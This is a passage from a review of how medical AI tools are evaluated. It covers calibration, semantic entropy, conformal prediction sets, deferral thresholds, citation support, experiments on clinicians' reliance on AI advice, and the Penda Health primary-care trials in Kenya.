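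Tahermazandarani and colleagues found a larger improvement on 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.040, compared with 0.119 for GPT-4o. Wrong answers given with high confidence made up 3.4 per cent of GPT-5's answers and 18.0 per cent of GPT-4o's. However, MedMCQA has been public since 2022, so the models may have seen some of its questions in training and may be less well calibrated on new ones.

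GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in one respect. When the researchers removed the correct option, it chose "insufficient information" only 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. But it was less confident in its wrong choices, and 18.6 per cent of its answers were confident errors, compared with 42.8 per cent for GPT-4o. The test is a little unfair to both models, because the question still contained all its original information, so "none of these" would have described the problem better.

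*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 exam-style questions. The model was overconfident, giving at least 90 per cent confidence to 93.2 per cent of its answers when only 82.7 per cent were correct. Of its 237 errors, 180 had at least 90 per cent confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.146 on these questions and lower, at 0.084, on a set of difficult published diagnostic cases.

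A fifth of the questions in MetaMedQA have no correct medical option, and some ask about an organ that does not exist. When the right response was "I don't know or cannot answer", GPT-6 Sol chose it only 8.6 per cent of the time. This does not show that calibration has become worse since GPT-5. Finding out would require giving GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the models of late 2026 the same new questions.

A model's release date is a poor guide to its calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models on non-medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models but the worst calibrated. Larger models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared two versions of Llama that both answered about 95 per cent of questions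 about patients' records correctly, and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.123 for one and 0.039 for the other. Hospitals can't easily look up a model's calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' reports on nine recent models and found no calibration results.

Calibration also varies by subject. In Boie and colleagues' study, the average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A single ECE for all of medicine would hide this difference from a doctor who mostly asks about prevention.

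Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with fixed options, but doctors mostly want written answers. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, three older models rated their confidence in their own explanations of radiology reports, and they gave high confidence to 88.4 per cent of the worst errors. It is also unclear what a single confidence percentage would mean for the advice on the irregular heartbeat, because the drug could be right and the dose wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration for such open-ended answers unsolved.

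### Agreement between repeated answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question. Evaluators can ask it ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely they are spread. The usual measure is semantic entropy. In its simplest form it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. If all ten answers recommend the same drug, $H$ is 0. If eight recommend one drug and the other two each recommend a different one, $H$ is 0.92, and a split of four, three and three gives 1.57. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) proposes flagging a diagnosis for extra review when the entropy is above a set level.

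The method assumes that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. This is plausible when the model is guessing, but not when it has learned something false. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions. The models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them consistently. A medical equivalent might be a dose that was standard for decades before the guideline changed.

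Models can also be too consistent on clinical problems. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that repeated answers from models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed far more often than the models' low accuracy justified.

Asking several models could help, because each may give consistent answers and still disagree with the others (*CoE*, 2026). But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since AI judges have agreed with one another more than with physicians. For long answers, evaluators also have to decide which answers mean the same thing. Two answers that recommend the same drug at different doses should count as different.

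### Sets of diagnoses with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often such sets will contain the right one. For example, a developer might take 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and record the probability the model gave each correct diagnosis. The developer ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 90th is 15 per cent. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis that the model gives at least 15 per cent. If the model gives pneumonia 55 per cent, heart failure 25 per cent, a clot in the lung 16 per cent and everything else less than 5 per cent, the doctor sees the first three.

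If the new patient is like the other 99, the probability the model assigns to her correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100 patients, so it will be at or above the cut-off at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but a poor model needs large sets of diagnoses to meet it.

Mariya's sets came within 0.6 percentage points of their target coverage in all 24 settings tested. But at 90 per cent coverage, the smallest sets contained on average 63 per cent of the options and the largest 89 per cent. A doctor learns little from being told that the answer is probably among two or three of the four options. These were small models with low accuracy, and better ones would produce smaller sets.

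The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that new and past patients could be swapped without changing the statistics. The coverage guarantee depends on it, as *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains. A hospital whose patients are older or sicker than those in the developer's sample may not get the promised coverage.

The guarantee is also an average over patients, so coverage may be lower for some groups. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that a Llama model with a 90 per cent coverage target achieved only 85.2 per cent on diagnosis questions. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group if they have enough cases. The guarantee also averages over all the samples of past patients the developer might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025)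 warns that an unlucky sample can lead to poor coverage for all later patients. A hospital will use only one sample, so this is a concern if that sample is small.

Written answers are harder because they have no fixed list of options. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) tested methods that produce a set of candidate reports. The researchers first counted a candidate as acceptable only if all its findings matched the reference report, but too few candidates passed for the method to be useful. Their coverage targets were 70 and 55 per cent, much lower than most doctors would want.

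### Answering only when confident

Under deferral, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the remaining questions to a clinician. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but also fewer answers. For the 1,000 hypothetical answers, the options are:

| Confidence required | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
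| None | 1,000 | 255 | 25.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 165 | 20.6% | 110 |
| 95% | 500 | 75 | 15.0% | 320 |

Even the strictest threshold leaves 75 wrong answers, and the only way to remove them is to withhold every answer. Someone therefore needs to check a random sample of the confident answers, as with the outputs that an AI judge passes.

Deferral can still greatly reduce errors. In Mariya's study, the more accurate model got 43.9 per cent of the English questions wrong, but among the fifth it was most confident about, it got only 9.8 per cent wrong. A clinician would have had to handle the other four fifths.

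A confidence threshold that sounds strict may reduce errors only slightly. If GPT-6 Sol had answered only the MetaMedQA questions on which it was at least 90 per cent confident, its error rate would have fallen from 17.3 to 14.1 per cent. Accepting only the most confident 52.8 per cent of its answers would have reduced the error rate to 5.8 per cent. The threshold therefore has to be based on tests of the particular model, ideally on questions like those it will receive.

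Better calibration does not always make deferral work better. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options instead of writing text. Its ECE on MetaMedQA was 0.063, less than half that of GPT-6 Sol. Yet when each model answered about half the questions, both were about 94 per cent accurate. Deferral depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones and on how accurate the model is overall. A hospital should therefore ask for the error rate at each level of coverage as well as the ECE.

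The right threshold also depends on how much harm an error could do. A hospital might accept a 5 per cent error rate for advice on a mild rash but not for advice on the dose of a blood thinner.

### Whether the sources support the answer

Cited sources are a different kind of signal because the doctor can check them without relying on the system's assessment of its own answer. She needs to know whether the source exists, supports the claim, and applies to her patient. A tool might recommend a dose and cite a real trial that found it safe, but the trial is little help if her patient has failing kidneys and the trial excluded such people.

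Software can easily check that a source exists, but checking that it supports a statement means reading the relevant passage. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 24,060 statements from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, for medical questions. About half of the statements could be compared with a cited source, and an automated checker found that the source supported 47.1 per cent of these. The checker was stricter than human reviewers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 45.3 to 68.6). Of all the statements, 20.8 per cent were factual claims with no citation. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a doctor can't confirm it from the source provided.

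AI Overviews are for the public, and tools built for clinicians may do much better, but there is little independent evidence on those tools. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which system wrote them. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. It did best on source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points.

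This result shows which answers physicians preferred, but it is little evidence of whether the citations were accurate. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the text without its citations. The ranking was similar among physicians who did see the citations, but the median comparison took about two minutes, hardly enough time to open and read the references for two answers. The physicians also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify, with a kappa of 0.09.

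An answer with many citations can easily include one that does not support its claim. If each of 12 cited claims has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, and the chances are independent, there is a 54 per cent chance that all 12 are. The doctor would do better to check the one or two claims that determine the treatment than to check references at random.

Some tools cite the patient's own record, where a genuine entry can also mislead if, for example, a potassium result is from last year's admission. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) therefore counts a claim as supported only if the cited evidence is from the right patient, the right encounter and a consistent time. When a citation falls short, the cause matters because a better search would help only if the AI had missed the relevant document. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), reviewers with access to the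 hospital's record system checked 96 answers. They separated cases where the AI had found the relevant document but misused it from cases where it had missed the document or the record did not contain the information.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, argues that every claim should have a "receipt", a link to the specific evidence for it, because the person who signs a decision can check a receipt but not a model's confidence. Sánchez tested six leading models on financial documents and found that their accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points when the folder they worked from also contained irrelevant documents. Long patient records may cause a similar drop, although the study did not test them.

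Citations also cover only what the answer includes. Every citation in advice on an irregular heartbeat could be accurate even if the tool had overlooked a newer guideline that recommends a different drug. To find that guideline, someone would have to search beyond the sources the tool cited.

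## Testing whether clinicians rely on the right answers

An accurate citation or a well-calibrated confidence figure doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore it, and it can harm them if clinicians misread it. To test how clinicians respond, researchers run experiments using advice they already know to be right or wrong. In the standard design, a clinician reads a case and records a decision, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. The researchers usually make some of the advice wrong on purpose, because a good tool makes too few errors to study.

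### Two rates that measure appropriate reliance

The informative cases are those where the clinician and the tool initially disagree and one of them is right. The adoption rate is how often a clinician who was wrong adopts correct advice. The resistance rate is how often a clinician who was right keeps that answer when the advice is wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a clinician who always followed the tool would have an adoption rate of 100 per cent and a resistance rate of zero, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse.

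Suppose a group of doctors makes 200 decisions. Their first answer matches the tool's in 140 cases, of which 130 are right and 10 are wrong. In another 40 cases the doctor is wrong and the tool is right, and in the other 20 the doctor is right and the tool is wrong. After seeing the advice, the doctors adopt 28 of the 40 correct answers and reject 11 of the 20 wrong ones. A second group starts with the same answers but responds differently to the advice. Neither group changes an answer that the tool agrees with.

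| | Before the advice | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | | 28 of 40 (70%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | | 11 of 20 (55%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Answers that match the tool's | 140 (70%) | 177 (88.5%) | 177 (88.5%) |
| Right answers | 150 (75%) | 169 (84.5%) | 149 (74.5%) |

Both groups' final answers agreed with the tool 88.5 per cent of the time, but the advice raised the first group's accuracy by 9.5 points and slightly lowered the second's. Even the first group did no better than the tool alone, which was right in 170 cases. If the doctors had accepted all the correct advice and rejected all the wrong advice, they would have been right in 190.

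The rates can be imprecise even in a fairly large experiment. A resistance rate of 11 out of 20 decisions has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 34 to 74 per cent, and the true uncertainty is greater if a few doctors made most of those decisions.

Asking doctors for a first decision may also change what the experiment measures. A doctor who has already committed to an answer may resist advice that she would have accepted if she had seen it first, as many tools present it. She may also correct her own mistake because she looks at the case again. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, first alone and then with a language model's help. They could not consult books or websites between the rounds, which may have made the model seem more useful than it would in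 practice. A control group that reconsidered the cases without advice would show how much of any improvement came from the second look.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Radiologists in one experiment followed wrong suggestions most of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

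These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. The researchers also invented the suggestions, and a real product might make fewer errors or more obvious ones. The review considers it plausible that fluent language models cause more automation bias than older software, but found no direct test of this.

For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had GPT-4 write short fictional cases with diagnoses and recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and a physician reviewed the results. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50 per cent) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16 per cent). The 112 rejections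 include 26 cases in which participants ran out of time. Counting only recorded decisions, participants accepted 52 per cent of wrong recommendations and rejected 13 per cent of correct ones.

The participants had good reason to be suspicious of the recommendations, because they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly. But they did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice. A nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without the advice, so neither an adoption rate nor a resistance rate can be calculated from the study. The participants also came from a paid online panel that did not verify their professions for the researchers.

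Clinicians at work can also follow part of a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians often accepted some parts of an AI's treatment advice and rejected or delayed others. For numerical advice such as a dose, researchers can measure partial reliance with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

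If a doctor plans 40 mg, the tool recommends 80 mg and she settles on 50 mg, the weight she gives the advice, *w*, is 10/40, or 0.25. Appropriate reliance would mean a weight close to 1 when the advice is right and close to 0 when it is wrong.

Not all clinicians over-rely on AI advice. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, which Choudhury and colleagues also describe, 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice. They relied on correct advice more than on wrong advice, but mostly kept to their own judgment. Specialists judging images in their own field can check a suggestion more easily than a nurse can check a diagnosis from a short paragraph. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to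 verify.

### Failing to learn that the AI is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians discover an AI's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. In two experiments, physicians recruited online each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. They were told that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

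| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Hardly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "hardly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

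In the first experiment, the labels led physicians to withhold an effective drug from nearly half the patients in one group. In the second, the physicians gave a useless drug to most patients in the other group and concluded that it worked.

Following the labels also reduced the evidence that could have shown they were wrong. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and left only six or seven untreated, so she had few recoveries without the drug for comparison. With numbers this small, a physician who initially had some trust in the labels had reason to keep part of that trust. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians had no other knowledge of the disease. That lack of knowledge does less to justify the high ratings of the useless drug, because patients with either label recovered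 just as often without it.

At work, doctors would know the disease and could consult the patient's history, but they would wait weeks for results and might never learn what happened to some patients. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume clinicians will notice from experience that a tool's advice is poor.

### Advice from an AI or from a person

Labelling advice as AI-generated may make little difference to clinicians. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a randomised study found that internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as specialists' advice. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a specialist. These similar rates don't show that the physicians relied on the advice appropriately, because they could have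 adopted right and wrong recommendations equally often from both sources.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan et al., 2026) reports how physicians rated answers to their own clinical questions. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put 25 real dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence and rated the answers. They then submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated answers from the same systems and from human researchers, without knowing the source of each answer. The AI answers had a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages. The human answers in the second stage had the same overall median but were rated higher for reliability, new information and clarity.

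The comparison between stages doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the source. In the first stage, the physicians could ask the systems up to ten questions per dilemma, whereas in the second they received finished answers to different dilemmas. The study was also too small to rule out a difference of less than about half a point.

The more useful finding of the study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues is that physicians' satisfaction had little to do with the quality of the citations. Of o1's citations, 65 per cent did not exist, but this did not affect satisfaction. None of OpenEvidence's citations were invented, but this did not raise its ratings. The study did not measure whether the advice was correct, and nobody used it to treat patients. Even so, choosing among these tools by physicians' ratings would not have protected a hospital against invented references.

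Hiding the source from raters can also fail. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers from ChatGPT and physicians to questions about drug treatment, and all three evaluators could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT. The study also cites research by Weis and colleagues that found a bias against medical advice labelled as AI-generated, so a rater who recognises an AI answer may mark it down. Researchers who say their raters were blinded should ask them to guess each answer's source and report how often the guesses were right.

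### When a displayed signal helps

To test a signal, researchers can randomly assign clinicians to see the advice with or without it, then compare the adoption and resistance rates. Take the 60 disagreements from the earlier example and two hypothetical signals:

| | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | Right answers out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 28 of 40 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 39 |
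| Signal that only raises acceptance | 32 of 40 (80%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 41 |
| Signal that improves discrimination | 32 of 40 (80%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 45 |

A signal that makes doctors accept all advice more readily still improves their accuracy here, because when the doctors and the tool disagree, the tool is right twice as often. If the tool were right in 20 disagreements and wrong in 40, the same changes in the two rates would add two right answers and remove four. The extra errors may also be more dangerous than the ones the signal prevents. A study that reports only higher accuracy or more trust can therefore make a signal look safer than it is.

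Much of the research cannot distinguish these two kinds of signal. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Eleven of the 57 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Most of the other 46 measured only how people felt, so they did not test for a match. Not all of the 11 are strong evidence. Only six of the 57 studies directly measured whether trust matched competence, so at least five of the 11 must have relied on something else, such as higher diagnostic accuracy.

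Of the 53 studies in the review that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the AI easier to interpret or improved diagnosis. Twenty-two found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or making users overconfident, so at least seven studies found both. In one study that varied whether the recommendations were right, explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, although over-reliance also occurred.

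An explanation is most likely to help a doctor tell right advice from wrong when it points her to something she can check. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, give the example of a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. One system recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. Another identified the asthma, found a guideline that advised against adenosine for such patients, and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor can confirm the asthma in the patient's record and look up the guideline. But a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

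Few studies have tested whether clinicians rely on the right answers from language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier research mostly examined whether a model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how its explanation affected physicians. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and concluded that the practical value of explanations still needs to be proven.

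Displaying confidence can also make errors harder to catch. GPT-6 Sol gave high confidence figures for most of its wrong answers to exam-style questions, so doctors who believed those figures would have had less reason to question the answers.

**Past accuracy and endorsements.** Showing doctors a tool's overall accuracy or a hospital's approval could persuade them to accept more of its advice, but would not help them pick out the errors, because both apply equally to right and wrong answers. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted many wrong suggestions after seeing 10 right ones. All of them saw the same 10, so the result does not show how much the early success contributed. Vinas and colleagues did not tell physicians whether their fictitious AI had passed any validation. The researchers suggest that calling it experimental might have made the physicians take the recoveries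 more seriously, but did not test this.

Information about past accuracy would be more useful if it showed where the tool tends to fail. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment with physicians, suggests that clinicians new to a tool should work through test cases chosen to show its strengths and weaknesses. A doctor who had seen the tool give bad advice for several patients with kidney failure would know to be careful with similar patients. This is still largely a proposal, though Strong and colleagues found that studies with targeted training reported more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices.

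### Why questionnaires and rankings are weak evidence

Of the 57 studies of trust in the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 used questionnaires or similar self-reports, while only 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI. Twenty-eight reported increased trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system. Such an increase is good only if clinicians do not also become more willing to follow wrong advice.

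What clinicians say about an AI can differ from what they do with its advice. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, although its labels were meaningless. The researchers expected physicians who gave higher ratings to follow the labels more closely, but found no sign of this. In one of the two sets of cases used by Choudhury and colleagues, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale when the first wrong recommendation appeared. The participants evidently suspected a problem, but 16 of 34 still accepted the recommendation.

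Clinicians also tend to describe themselves as more independent than these experiments suggest. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, another review, found 18 studies of what physicians would do if they disagreed with an AI. Between 64 and 86 per cent of respondents said that physicians would follow their own judgment or consult a senior colleague. These answers may be sincere, but they apply only when a physician notices a disagreement, and a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may never form a different opinion.

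Yan and colleagues tried to get closer to behaviour by asking physicians which system they would be willing to rely on. Three physicians ranked answers from three systems to 315 cases with images, mostly from exams and textbooks. The systems were OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. The physicians ranked o3 with tools first in 154 cases, more often than either of the others. They also preferred its visible reasoning in 84 per cent of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. Physicians could find citations reassuring without checking whether they are real, so this finding may not conflict with Ben Shitrit and colleagues' result.

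The favourite system was right in only 34.9 per cent of cases, according to an AI judge that compared its answers with the reference answers. The physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers (23.9 per cent) first, and these made up nearly a third of its first-place answers.

Yan and colleagues call those 49 cases over-reliance, but a ranking can't establish that. When all three answers are wrong, a physician still has to rank one first, and might not be willing to use it. The ranking also exaggerates distrust, because only one answer can rank first even when two are right. Without tools, o3 gave 70 right answers, and the researchers counted the 37 that did not rank first as "AI aversion". The physicians also never made their own decisions, so the study can't show whether any of the answers would have changed what they did. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose which system to test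 next, but it would need an experiment with real decisions to find out whether clinicians rely on that system appropriately.

### What attitudes can still explain

A clinician who distrusts an accurate tool may ignore advice that would help patients. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

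Distrust is one possible explanation, but the physicians may also have asked the model poor questions or failed to recognise its better suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions later work suggesting that physicians benefit more when they are trained in AI or use the model as part of a collaborative workflow. Those benefits would be harder to explain if distrust were the only obstacle.

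Trust can also fall sharply after a visible mistake. Strong and colleagues found studies in which this happened even though the system was still performing within its expected range. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time will make about one error in every 20 answers, and a doctor who stops using it after the first error also loses the correct answers it would have given. Repeating questionnaires over time could detect such a drop while the hospital can still respond.

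Attitudes can also help explain the adoption and resistance rates. In the worked example, the doctors failed to adopt correct advice in 12 of 40 cases. If they say they could not verify it, the developer might add better sources. If they doubt their own ability to use the tool safely, training might help more, as Choudhury and colleagues suggest. If they fear blame for following an AI, neither would solve the problem, and the hospital would have to make clear who is responsible. Strong and colleagues recommend that the same study measure stated trust, observed behaviour and whether the AI was right, and that it vary the AI's error rate and the time pressure on clinicians.

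## What trials with real patients found when both signals and results were measured

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians judged written or simulated cases, but a few studies have followed real patients. The most informative come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, which tested one AI tool twice in 2025. In both studies, physicians who reviewed the records rated care more highly when clinicians had the tool. Neither study found a statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes.

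### The first Penda Health study

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and often work without a doctor to consult, see most of Penda's patients. They make every decision, but a tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record while they fill it in. When an officer finishes a section, the tool displays a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues.

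*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups total 39,579. The first month was a trial run, and the main results cover visits between 1 March and 18 April 2025. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

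To measure errors, the researchers had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly sampled visits. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, the physicians rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

| | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided | Approximate error rate without and with the tool |
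|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

The last column, which follows from the other two, shows that the physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits even when clinicians had the tool.

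The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29 when two of them rated the same visit). Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it doesn't explain the improvement. A shared preference for fuller notes might explain part of it, because the raters saw only the record. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it.

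AI judges found larger improvements than the physicians did. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5 per cent when judged by GPT-4.1 and 19.1 per cent when judged by o3. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because the clinicians had already revised their records in response to a language model. Another model from the same company might well rate those changes favourably.

### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

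Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning the tool's last check of at least one section still produced a red alert. The tool ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. At first, the share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Clinicians with the tool were acknowledging many alerts without changing anything, or not seeing them at all.

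Penda's staff then made the tool faster and coached clinicians to fill in the record during the visit, before the patient left to collect the medicine. They also told each clinician how her left-in-red rate compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3 per cent in the first month and 12.7 per cent in the main period. The two intervals overlap, and several things changed at once, so the study can't show how much the coaching contributed.

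Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that trigger a red alert. The share of visits in which the first check of any section was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while it stayed between 45 and 50 per cent in the comparison group.

The left-in-red rate has some value as a trust signal because it agreed with the physicians' ratings. The physicians found treatment errors in 68.1 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, 54.0 per cent of those that ended yellow and 33.6 per cent of those that ended green. Diagnosis showed a similar pattern, but for tests the colour made no clear difference. A green tick is weak evidence that a treatment plan is sound, since the physicians found errors in a third of the green plans.

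### What patients reported

Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39 per cent of them. Of those who answered, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Rates of unplanned return visits were also similar, at 6.0 and 6.2 per cent respectively.

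Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Among patients whose medicines a physician judged inappropriate, 7.9 per cent sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were happier when they got the medicines they felt they needed. A tool that discouraged unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care but disappoint patients.

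Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one about a death in each group. In both cases, the tool had produced red alerts that might have helped, but the clinician in the comparison group could not see them. The patient who died in the group using the tool was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, which were unreliable in the first month. The reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk, though staff may not have noticed or reported every problem.

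### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, Penda's clinics began a second one, mainly to test whether the tool helps patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The trial was cluster-randomised, which means that the researchers assigned patients in groups instead of individually, and each group was all the patients who saw the same clinical officer. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 officers at 16 clinics, and 52 of the officers had the tool.

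The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research staff telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six then reviewed each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew whether the officer had used AI.

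| | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| More appropriate diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| More appropriate treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| More comprehensive note | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |

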